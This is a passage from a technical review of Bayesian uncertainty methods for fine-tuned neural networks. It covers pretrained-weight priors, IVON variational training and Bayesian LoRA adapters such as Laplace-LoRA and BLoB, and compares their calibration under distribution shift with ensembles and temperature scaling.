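The "explicit ensemble" that Mühlematter and colleagues report beating consists of copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint. Turkoglu and colleagues also start from the same pretrained image models throughout. This is the right baseline for someone who has only one checkpoint, but it is weaker than the 2019 ensembles, whose members were trained entirely separately. In the Plex experiments, separate pretraining made the ensemble's gain in uncertainty score about six times as large. A low-compute method that matches an ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint therefore may not match an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

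Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same checkpoint seem to differ enough to help when fine-tuning moves them far from the starting weights and leaves each one somewhat overfitted. The large gains on the image tasks and small gains on DistilBERT fit this pattern. One can measure the gain in a particular case by fine-tuning two members and comparing their average Brier score with the score of their averaged prediction, using labelled data from the shifted distribution. On average, adding more members of the same kind would at most double that gain. If the gain from two is negligible, adding a model with different pretraining is a better use of computation than adding more members from the same checkpoint.

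## Can pretraining supply a better Bayesian prior?

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. The training objective does not refer to them, and its usual penalty pulls every weight towards zero. A Bayesian method can instead turn what the model learned in pretraining into a prior for the new task. The prior matters because it determines the weights that the task's data do not, and predictions on shifted inputs often depend on those weights.

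### How an ordinary prior fails under shift

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why Bayesian networks do surprisingly badly on corrupted images. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from close to the exact posterior but takes hours on eight processors even for small networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer Bayesian network sampled this way was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network.

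The simplest case of the problem involves MNIST digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results. If $x_k$ is always zero, the weight never affects the output, so the data carry no information about it and its posterior equals its prior:

$$p(w_k \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_k).$$

Ordinary training shrinks such a weight to zero, because only the penalty on large weights affects it, and the trained network then ignores the pixel. In each network drawn from the posterior, the weight instead has a random value. This does no harm until a test image has noise in its corners. The digit experiments used a prior variance of 0.01, so if noise gave 100 of these pixels a value of 1, the input to each unit would change by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1$.

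Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove the error, because the later layers are nonlinear. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions average to zero and only the variance grows, which is what we want for an unfamiliar input.

Black corners are a special case of a general problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. The data then constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which affects the network's output once noise makes the pixels unequal. Izmailov and colleagues proved that any such linear dependency leaves a direction in which the posterior equals the prior. For convolutional networks, the dependency has to hold within the small patches that the first layer processes. Shifting an image sideways preserves these dependencies and noise breaks them, which is consistent with the Bayesian networks doing well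 on shifted images and badly on noisy ones.

These are the accuracies of a small fully connected network on digits:

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Variational inference, the cruder Bayesian approximation, did better on every corruption shown. It usually treats each weight as independent, so it can't represent a posterior that is narrow for the sum of two weights but wide for their difference. It therefore keeps both fairly narrow and avoids most of the damage, except from pixels that are always black. Deep ensembles also avoid the problem, because each member is trained in the ordinary way. This is another reason not to attribute their success under shift to approximating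 the posterior well.

### Matching the prior to the inputs

The proposed remedy gives the first-layer weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior is

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma_x + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. For a direction in which the inputs never change, the prior variance is just $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights stay close to zero.

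The covariance prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many shifts. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. The prior did not help much with fog or brightness, which change the average pixel value. Those shifts required a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero. The covariance prior also did not help with misleading features. When Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that revealed the class in training but not in testing, the fully connected network scored 87.0% with the new prior and 90.8% with the ordinary one. The misleading pixels varied a lot, so the prior constrained their weights less.

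Small datasets leave more directions undetermined, which makes the prior more important. With 50 training digits, the sampled networks got 53.4% right and a single network got 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits they were equally accurate. People often fine-tune on datasets this small, and a pretrained model has already been trained on inputs that vary in many more ways than the fine-tuning data.

### From a checkpoint to a prior

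Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, built a prior from pretrained image networks in three steps.

1. **Fit a Gaussian around the checkpoint.** Continue pretraining for a while and save snapshots $w_1, \dots, w_S$ of the weights. Their mean $\mu$ becomes the centre of the Gaussian. The covariance combines each weight's own variance with a low-rank part that records which weights move together:

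$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S}(w_t - \mu)(w_t - \mu)^\top$$

2. **Widen it.** Multiply the covariance by a scale factor $\lambda \geq 1$, chosen on held-out data from the new task. Pretraining on a large dataset makes the Gaussian narrow, but being certain about the weights for one task doesn't justify the same certainty about another.

3. **Use it as the prior for the new task.** The new last layer, with weights $V$, has no pretrained counterpart and gets an ordinary zero-mean prior with variance $\tau$. One can then train a single network or sample several from the posterior and average their predictions.

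For a single network, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(w, V) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w, V) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}(w - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (w - \mu) + \frac{1}{2\tau}\lVert V \rVert^2.$$

Ordinary fine-tuning starts at $w = \mu$ but has $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\lambda$ as its middle term, so it penalises distance from zero. The new term penalises distance from the pretrained weights, most strongly in directions where the snapshots varied little. If the fitted variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, then with $\lambda = 1$, moving one unit from $\mu$ adds 0.5 to the loss in the first direction and 50 in the second. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalties fall to 0.05 and 5. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalty disappears and pretraining affects only where fine-tuning starts.

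In principle, this prior should also reduce the problem with undetermined weights, because a weight that the new data don't constrain would stay near its pretrained value instead of taking a random value around zero. Izmailov and colleagues argue that Gaussians fitted to training snapshots have little variance in such directions anyway, because the penalty on large weights has already shrunk the weights in those directions. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did not test their prior on the noisy images where the failure was worst.

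### Separating the prior from the averaging

The main experiments used a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, then adapted it to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and datasets of flowers and pets. The Bayesian average combined ten posterior samples, and the ensemble had the same number of ordinarily fine-tuned networks. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Pretrained prior, one network | Pretrained prior, averaged |
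|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.0% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 43.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 32.3% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.9% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| 50,000 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

With 1,000 images, the prior alone lowered the error by 10.0 points and averaging lowered it by another 5.2. Averaging ordinary fine-tuned networks lowered their error by nearly as much, 4.5 points. The Bayesian average therefore beat the ensemble mainly because it had a better prior. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would need an ensemble whose members all use the pretrained prior.

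On CIFAR-100, the averaging itself looked more valuable. With 1,000 images, the prior lowered the error by 4.4 points and Bayesian averaging lowered it by another 3.8, while averaging ordinary networks lowered it by only 1.5 points. On the flower photographs, almost all of the gain came from the prior. Bayesian averaging under a zero-mean prior did badly, with an error of 44.9% on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 images.

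The paper also attributes part of the gain to the learned covariance. Moving the pretrained weights along the covariance's five leading directions raised the CIFAR-10 test loss much less than moving them in random directions. On CIFAR-100, the full covariance gave lower error than a prior with the same centre and equal variance in every direction. Performance improved as the covariance's low-rank part gained directions, then levelled off.

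The Bayesian average with the pretrained prior also had the best in-distribution log loss. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than Bayesian inference with a zero-mean prior but had worse log loss, so its confidence must have been poorly calibrated. The comparison didn't include temperature scaling, which might have corrected much of this miscalibration.

### What survives on a shifted test set

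The only shifted test was CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table uses the error rates that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues published to compare how well the gains from the prior and from averaging carry over to CIFAR-10.1. It shows the reduction in error, in percentage points, from adding the prior and the further reduction from then averaging.

| Training images | Prior, CIFAR-10 | Prior, CIFAR-10.1 | Averaging, CIFAR-10 | Averaging, CIFAR-10.1 |
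|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With 100 or 1,000 training images, the prior's benefit fell by more than half on the shifted images. The benefit of averaging fell less, and with 1,000 or more training images it was slightly larger than the prior's. The individual differences are uncertain because most of the error rates for the smaller training sets have standard errors of one to three points.

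CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild shift, and the paper reports only error rates on it, not ECE or log loss. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained prior can make a model more accurate on slightly different photographs, but not whether it makes the model's confidence more trustworthy.

### A stronger baseline

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, tried to reproduce these gains and found that ordinary fine-tuning worked far better than the original paper had reported. The original paper gave its accuracy as about 64% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the same number of images and the same architecture, they reached 78% to 82%, about the same as the full Bayesian average had achieved with the pretrained prior.

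They compared three ways of training a single network on five datasets, tuning each method separately for every training set. With 5 to 300 examples per class, the pretrained priors gave little or no benefit on two datasets, gains of 1.5 to 3 points on two others, and a gain of more than 8 points on one. Pretrained priors can therefore help, but the large gains on CIFAR-10 came mostly from a weak baseline.

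The replication also casts doubt on the learned covariance. The original code multiplied the diagonal part of the covariance by $\lambda$ but the low-rank part by $\lambda^2$, so with $\lambda = 10$ the low-rank part was ten times too wide relative to the rest. It also applied the ordinary penalty towards zero on top of the new prior. After correcting both errors, Harvey and colleagues found that a prior with equal variance in every direction was competitive with the learned covariance:

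$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda I)$$

This simpler prior, from 2006, penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The replication also found no consistent support for the original explanation that pretrained priors align the training loss with the test loss.

These results concern single networks, so they don't show what Bayesian averaging would add to a well-tuned baseline. Averaging had also held up better on CIFAR-10.1. The case for using a pretrained prior is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022, but the replication does little to weaken the case for averaging.

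### Obstacles for large models

Even with a covariance of rank 5, the prior needs seven numbers per weight, one for the mean, one for the variance and five for the low-rank part. This is manageable for a 50-layer image network. For the 7-billion-weight language model discussed earlier, the prior would take up 98 GB, seven times as much as the model.

Fitting the covariance also requires the pretraining data and about 30 further passes through them. Whoever trained the model would need to do this only once and could then publish the prior along with the weights, but others often have only the checkpoint. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which adapts pretrained models of the forces between atoms, rejects this kind of prior because someone would have to construct it during pretraining.

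A prior with equal variance in every direction avoids both problems because it needs only the checkpoint. LoRA can do something similar with even less memory. A penalty on the matrices LoRA adds pulls the model back towards the checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues prevented overfitting this way.

The scale factor remains hard to choose. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that making the prior too narrow hurt accuracy much more than making it too wide. They chose the scale on held-out data from the new task, so it may not be the best value for a later shift. A single factor also widens the prior by the same proportion in every direction, so when a task is far from the pretraining data, the factor can't keep the knowledge that still applies while discarding the rest. A factor large enough to remove the wrong assumptions leaves little more than ordinary fine-tuning.

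### Newer priors centred on pretrained weights

Work from 2025 mostly uses the simpler form. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) trains an ordinary network on simulated materials data, then centres the prior for real experiments on that network's weights. Only some layers need to be Bayesian, which reduces computation. The paper also compares several prior widths.

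*A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) also centres its weight distributions on transferred values. It sets their standard deviation to 0.1 instead of the software's default of 0.05, warning that the narrower setting may hurt performance under a large shift. Both papers set the scale by hand, so the problem of choosing it remains.

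*Neural Thickets* (2026) gives some reason to think that simple Gaussians are adequate. It finds that one can usefully treat pretrained weights as Gaussian random variables, even though nobody trained them to have that property. Its method, RandOpt, randomly perturbs the weights and selects among the resulting networks. An older method, PEP, averages the predictions of perturbed networks without selecting any. The selection step matters because a Bayesian prior is supposed to be reasonable on average, whereas RandOpt needs only some of its sampled networks to be good.

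### Priors that take account of the inputs

A prior centred on a checkpoint expresses beliefs about weights, and whether those beliefs lead to caution on unfamiliar inputs is a matter of luck. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, specify the caution directly. Their model predicts deaths in hospital from patient records and chest X-rays. They assemble a set $X_c$ of inputs on which the model ought to be unsure and train it to maximise

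$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\bigr] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[c(X_c, w)\bigr].$$

The first two terms are ordinary variational inference with approximate posterior $q$ and prior $p$. The last term penalizes confident predictions on $X_c$. Some of those inputs are artificially damaged, for example by blurring the X-ray or reversing the order of the record. Others come from real patients whose X-ray and record match poorly according to a network trained without labels.

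Lechuga López and colleagues report substantial gains in selective prediction, where the model passes its least certain cases to a clinician. However, the training and test data came from the same two hospital databases, and the method requires someone to anticipate which kinds of damage will matter. Pretraining helps here by finding ambiguous patients, but it doesn't supply the prior's centre.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, go further and let the prior depend on the new input itself. In a standard Bayesian network, seeing an unlabelled test input $x^*$ doesn't change the distribution over the weights. Their prior does change. For two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the first class on training input $x_i$, and $p_*$ the same for the new input. The prior is then

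$$p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto p_*(1 - p_*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i (1 - p_i).$$

Each factor is largest, at 0.25, when the network gives the input a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, the factor is only 0.09. On the training inputs, the labels counteract this bias toward uncertain predictions. The new input has no label, so the bias remains there unless the training data force a confident prediction.

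Recomputing the posterior for every new input would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes in a summary of the training data and the new input, and outputs a Gaussian over the weights of the last layer. To prepare it for shifts, they repeatedly draw small random samples from the training set, some of which will differ noticeably from the full set by chance. This can simulate a change in how common certain inputs are, but it can't produce kinds of input that the training set lacks. The supporting theorem also assumes that the training data cover the test distribution.

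The method was more accurate than three alternatives, including the Gaussian-process layer used in Plex, in all six image tests. In three of those tests, 90% of the test images had a corruption that affected only 10% of the training images, so the networks had already trained on some images with the shift. The published results on real data cover only accuracy and squared error, and the clearest evidence of better uncertainty comes from small synthetic problems. The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles.

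This prior does not come from a large pretrained model either. The features come from a small network trained on the task's own data, and the prior over the last layer depends only on the inputs. A large pretrained encoder could supply the features instead, but the features of the satellite models discussed earlier barely changed under cloud, so a prior based on them would barely change either.

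## Can Bayesian methods run on networks with billions of parameters, and do they help under shift?

Even with a good prior, most approximations to the posterior take too much compute for a model with billions of weights. Researchers have found two ways round this. One is to train with an optimiser that learns a variance for every weight. The other is to fine-tune with LoRA as usual and then estimate the uncertainty of only the few million added weights. Both reduce overconfidence, and the LoRA methods also do so on questions from datasets the model wasn't fine-tuned on. However, temperature scaling removes most of this overconfidence on in-distribution data, and there is little evidence on how it compares with the Bayesian methods under shift.

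### What a variance per weight costs

In variational inference, the approximate posterior $q(w)$ is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\bar{\ell}(w)\bigr] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average training loss, $p$ is the prior and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. The first term favours weights that fit the data even after random disturbance by $q$. The second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

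The older approach treats $m$ and $\sigma$ as ordinary parameters and trains both by gradient descent, which doubles the number of trained values. For a model with 7 billion weights, Adam's running averages would take 112 GB instead of 56 GB. The gradients are also noisy because each step uses randomly drawn weights. The approach often gave poor accuracy even on medium-sized networks.

### How IVON gets variances from an Adam-like update

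Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, avoid the extra memory with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), the optimiser that Rosso and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight. IVON keeps a running estimate $h$ of the loss's curvature instead, and calculates the variance from it. Each training step works as follows, with all operations applied to each weight separately:

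1. Draw weights $w$ from the current Gaussian and compute the gradient $\hat{g}$ on a small batch of data.
2. Estimate the curvature: $\hat{h} = \hat{g}\,(w - m)/\sigma^2$.
3. Update the running average of gradients: $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat{g}$.
4. Update the running curvature:

$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat{h} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta_2)^2\,\frac{(h - \hat{h})^2}{h+\delta}$$

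5. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(\bar{g} + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\bar{g} = g/(1-\beta_1^t)$ corrects for starting the average at zero.
6. Set the standard deviation: $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}$.

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $t$ counts the steps, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change. The constant $\delta$ is the usual penalty on large weights, which acts as the prior.

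The second step works because the gradient changes faster where the loss is more curved. Suppose the gradient near $m$ is $g_0 + c\,(w - m)$, where $c$ is the curvature. Multiplying by $(w-m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over draws of $w$ removes $g_0$ and leaves $c$. A single draw gives a very noisy estimate, so $\beta_2$ has to be close to 1. Shen and colleagues used 0.99999 for their language models.

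A single estimate can also be negative, which would make the formula for $\sigma$ meaningless. The last term in step 4 prevents this. Write $a = h + \delta$ and $e = (1-\beta_2)(\hat{h} - h)$. The new value of $h + \delta$ is then

$$a + e + \frac{e^2}{2a} = \frac{a^2 + (a + e)^2}{2a} \;\geq\; \frac{a}{2},$$

so it can at most halve in one step and never reaches zero.

As in the Laplace approximation, weights get a larger variance in directions where the loss is flat. With 10,000 training examples, the standard deviation is 0.01 when $h+\delta = 1$ and 0.1 when $h+\delta = 0.01$.

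IVON stores as many values per weight as Adam and takes nearly the same time to train, but using it to sample networks for prediction takes extra memory and computation. Sampling new weights requires keeping IVON's curvature estimates after training, when Adam's averages could be discarded. At 16 bits each, these estimates would add 14 GB to a 7-billion-weight model. Averaging the predictions of ten sampled networks also takes ten passes through the model for every input.

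### How well IVON works

The largest network that Shen and colleagues trained from scratch was a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights, on about 49 billion tokens of text. IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, the standard version of Adam. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss per token, so IVON's log loss was about 0.03 lower. IVON also lowered perplexity by 0.4 at 355 million weights and by 0.2 at 125 million. These results show that variational training can match ordinary training at this scale, but the experiments did not test training from scratch with billions of weights.

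The image results show more clearly how much of the gain is Bayesian. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 75.2% and 0.066 for AdamW. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a stronger baseline for this kind of network, at 76.6% and 0.038. Using only IVON's mean weights gave 77.3% and 0.035. Most of the accuracy gain over SGD therefore came from a better single network, and most of the calibration gain came from averaging 64 samples. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

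On clean CIFAR-10 images, a small network had a log loss of 0.219 when trained with IVON and 0.288 when trained with gradient descent. A deep ensemble of five networks reached 0.198, and an ensemble of five IVON networks reached 0.179. IVON is therefore a good general-purpose optimiser, and it also did best on mildly corrupted images. On severely corrupted images, however, SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited late in training, clearly beat it.

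Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned all 440 million weights of DeBERTaV3, a pretrained language model. IVON raised the average score over eight tasks from 90.7 to 91.1. However, the model's developers had reported an average of 91.4 with AdamW, a result Shen and colleagues could not reproduce. This test used only the mean weights, so it measured IVON's performance as an optimiser, not the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

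### A Gaussian around the fine-tuned weights

The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights $\theta^*$ as a peak of the posterior, where the slope is zero. A second-order expansion around the peak is then

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\theta^* \mid \mathcal{D}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\, (\theta - \theta^*), \qquad H = F + \kappa I.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, which approximates the curvature of the training loss and can't be negative. The constant $\kappa$ is the precision of a zero-centred Gaussian prior. Taking the exponential of this expression gives a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$ with covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$.

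For a 7-billion-weight model, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) made the problem manageable in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* by treating only the LoRA weights as uncertain. They tested this method, Laplace-LoRA, on LLaMA-2-7B.

Yang and colleagues used rank-8 matrices on the queries, the values and the output layer. The matrices for the queries and values have 4.2 million weights, as in the LoRA ensembles described earlier, and those for the output layer add roughly 0.3 million. Yang and colleagues report a higher total of roughly 6 million, but either figure is less than 0.1% of the model.

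Even 6 million weights would need a matrix with 36 trillion entries, so Laplace-LoRA makes two more approximations. The first ignores curvature between different weight matrices and splits each remaining block into two factors:

$$F_\ell \approx N\; \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $a$ is the input to the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. The formula treats the inputs and gradients as independent.

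The half of an adapter that maps 4,096 inputs to 8 outputs has 32,768 weights, so its full block of curvature would have over a billion entries. The two factors have only $4{,}096^2 + 8^2$, or about 16.8 million. But this is as many as the pretrained matrix has, so storing them all would cancel LoRA's memory savings. The second approximation therefore stores the large factor in low-rank form, which would need about 41,000 numbers at rank 10.

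These correlations between weights seem to matter. When Yang and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the curvature, ECE and log loss no longer improved consistently.

### From uncertain weights to softer probabilities

Laplace-LoRA doesn't run the model repeatedly with sampled weights. It assumes that small changes in the weights change the logits linearly. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits for one input, the logits then have a Gaussian distribution,

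$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(x),\; J \Sigma J^\top\bigr),$$

and the prediction is the average of the probabilities over random draws of the logits. Take two answers whose logits differ by 4. A plain model gives the first a probability of 0.98. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4, the average probability falls to about 0.82. The effect resembles temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input, which is larger where the answer depends strongly on weights that the data left uncertain.

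One can set the prior's precision without a validation set by maximising an estimate of how probable the training labels are under the whole model. Temperature scaling needs a validation set, because a temperature fitted to training data the model has overfitted would not correct anything. Not needing one is an advantage for someone with only a few hundred labelled examples.

Yang and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA used 1% to 5% more memory than LoRA fine-tuning alone, and they estimated that a single Laplace fit added about 1% more time. These figures cover fine-tuning and estimating the curvature, but not prediction. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured memory during prediction in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian adapters. Laplace-LoRA needed far more than any other method, and the gap widened for larger models. So Laplace-LoRA adds little memory or time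 to training, but its memory use during prediction may make it hard to deploy.

### What later adapters change

Later methods mainly differ in which part of the adapter is random and how they choose its spread. LoRA adds a product $BA$ to each frozen matrix $W_0$.

*BLoB* (2024) learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. It gives each entry of $A$ a mean and a variance and keeps $B$ fixed for any given prediction, so a sampled matrix is

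$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \circ \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Because training itself uses sampled weights, BLoB can change the mean as well as the spread. Laplace-LoRA leaves the fine-tuned weights where they are.

ScalaBL, an earlier method from members of the Bayesian Adaptation Gym team, places a vector $s$ of eight random numbers between the two matrices, giving $W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. It learns a mean and a variance for each entry of $s$, while $A$ and $B$ are ordinary trained matrices.

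*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a trained adapter. It factors $B$ into $U\,\text{diag}(s)\,V^\top$ and rewrites the adapter as $U\,\text{diag}(s)$ times $V^\top A$. It then adds noise proportional to $\sigma_q / s_i$ to row $i$ of the second matrix. Multiplying by $s_i$ cancels the division, so the noise has the same size in all eight output directions. A search finds the largest $\sigma_q$ that leaves the log loss on a chosen dataset nearly unchanged. This is a practical rule for setting the spread of the noise and, unlike the Laplace approximation, doesn't derive it from Bayes' rule.

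IVON can replace Adam wherever Adam is used, so it could also train an adapter. The table gives the number of uncertain values in rank-8 adapters on the 64 query and value matrices of the 7-billion-weight model.

| Method | Random values | Numbers that set the spread | When it sets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.2 million | low-rank curvature factors | after fine-tuning |
| IVON on the adapter | 4.2 million | 4.2 million | during fine-tuning |
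| BLoB | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | during fine-tuning |
| ScalaBL | 512 | 512 | during fine-tuning |
| Training-free method | 2.1 million | 1, plus the adapter's own singular values | after fine-tuning |

C-LoRA (2026) adds small modules that adjust the posterior uncertainty for each example, according to Turkoglu and colleagues. Its aim resembles that of Slavutsky and Blei's input-dependent prior, but it works on adapters attached to a frozen model.

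### In-distribution: how much is left after temperature scaling?

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on six sets of commonsense questions. They held out a fifth of the training data and used it first to choose the most accurate checkpoint, then to tune either a temperature or the Laplace prior.

| Questions | Log loss: plain | Temperature | Laplace | ECE: plain | Temperature | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
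| Winogrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest log loss on all six sets, but temperature scaling alone achieved at least 85% of the same reduction on five of them. On the sixth, a set of elementary science questions called OpenBookQA, temperature scaling achieved 44%.

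Choosing the most accurate checkpoint did not prevent overconfidence. The plain model's log loss on Winogrande medium was 2.43 at that checkpoint, higher than the 1.51 after a fixed 5,000 steps in a separate run on all the training data. Accuracy can keep improving while the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, so early stopping would have to be based on log loss to help reliably.

Small ensembles did not help much either. In the run with fixed steps, an ensemble of three LoRA models lowered the log loss on Winogrande small from 3.15 to 2.46, while Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.60. When overconfident members agree, averaging their predictions leaves most of the overconfidence in place. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble's averaged prediction would make the comparison fairer, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Samplawski and colleagues did this.

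Samplawski and colleagues repeated this kind of test with the newer Qwen3 models. They ran each method four times and used ten members in each ensemble. These are the results for the two smallest models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions.

| Method | ECE, 0.6 billion | Log loss, 0.6 billion | ECE, 1.7 billion | Log loss, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.363 | 3.96 | 0.200 | 1.97 |
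| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 1.06 | 0.064 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.245 | 2.53 | 0.147 | 1.42 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.057 | 1.03 | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| Training-free method | 0.224 | 2.03 | 0.145 | 1.23 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.63 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 1.02 | 0.072 | 0.60 |

BLoB and ScalaBL beat temperature scaling on log loss for both models. BLoB's advantage fell from 0.16 for the smaller model to 0.02 for the larger one, while ScalaBL's stayed at about 0.05. On OpenBookQA, BLoB's advantage fell from 0.04 to zero for the same models. BLoB was also more accurate than plain LoRA on ARC-Challenge with the smallest model (63.3% against 60.1%), so part of its gain came from better weights rather than from representing uncertainty. The training-free method probably did badly because it uses the training data to set its noise level. An overfitted adapter has a very low loss on that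 data, which leaves little room to add noise within the tolerance.

The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. With an 8-billion-weight model and training sets from 160 to 10,234 Winogrande examples, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than plain LoRA on the small sets, and all methods were similarly calibrated on the large ones. About 30,000 validation examples were available for temperature scaling on this dataset, which someone with 160 training examples would not have. Fitting a single temperature requires far fewer, but the practical case for the Bayesian methods is still strongest with the smallest training sets.

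Much of the overconfidence these methods correct comes from fine-tuning. On MathVerse, a set of math questions about diagrams, plain LoRA raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, but it made the model so much more confident that log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76. In a case like that, the best correction would be not to fine-tune.

### Under shift: new questions and noisy images

To test shift, Yang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA for 5,000 steps and gave it questions from other datasets. The ARC questions are similar to the training questions, but those on the four professional subjects from the MMLU exam collection differ much more.

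| Test questions | Accuracy: plain | Laplace | ECE: plain | Ensemble of three | Laplace | Log loss: plain | Ensemble of three | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 78.5% | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 69.2% | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Health | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.342 | 0.310 | 0.179 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
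| Computer science | 42.0% | 45.1% | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 39.1% | 0.384 | 0.317 | 0.255 | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.3% | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.247 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.74 |

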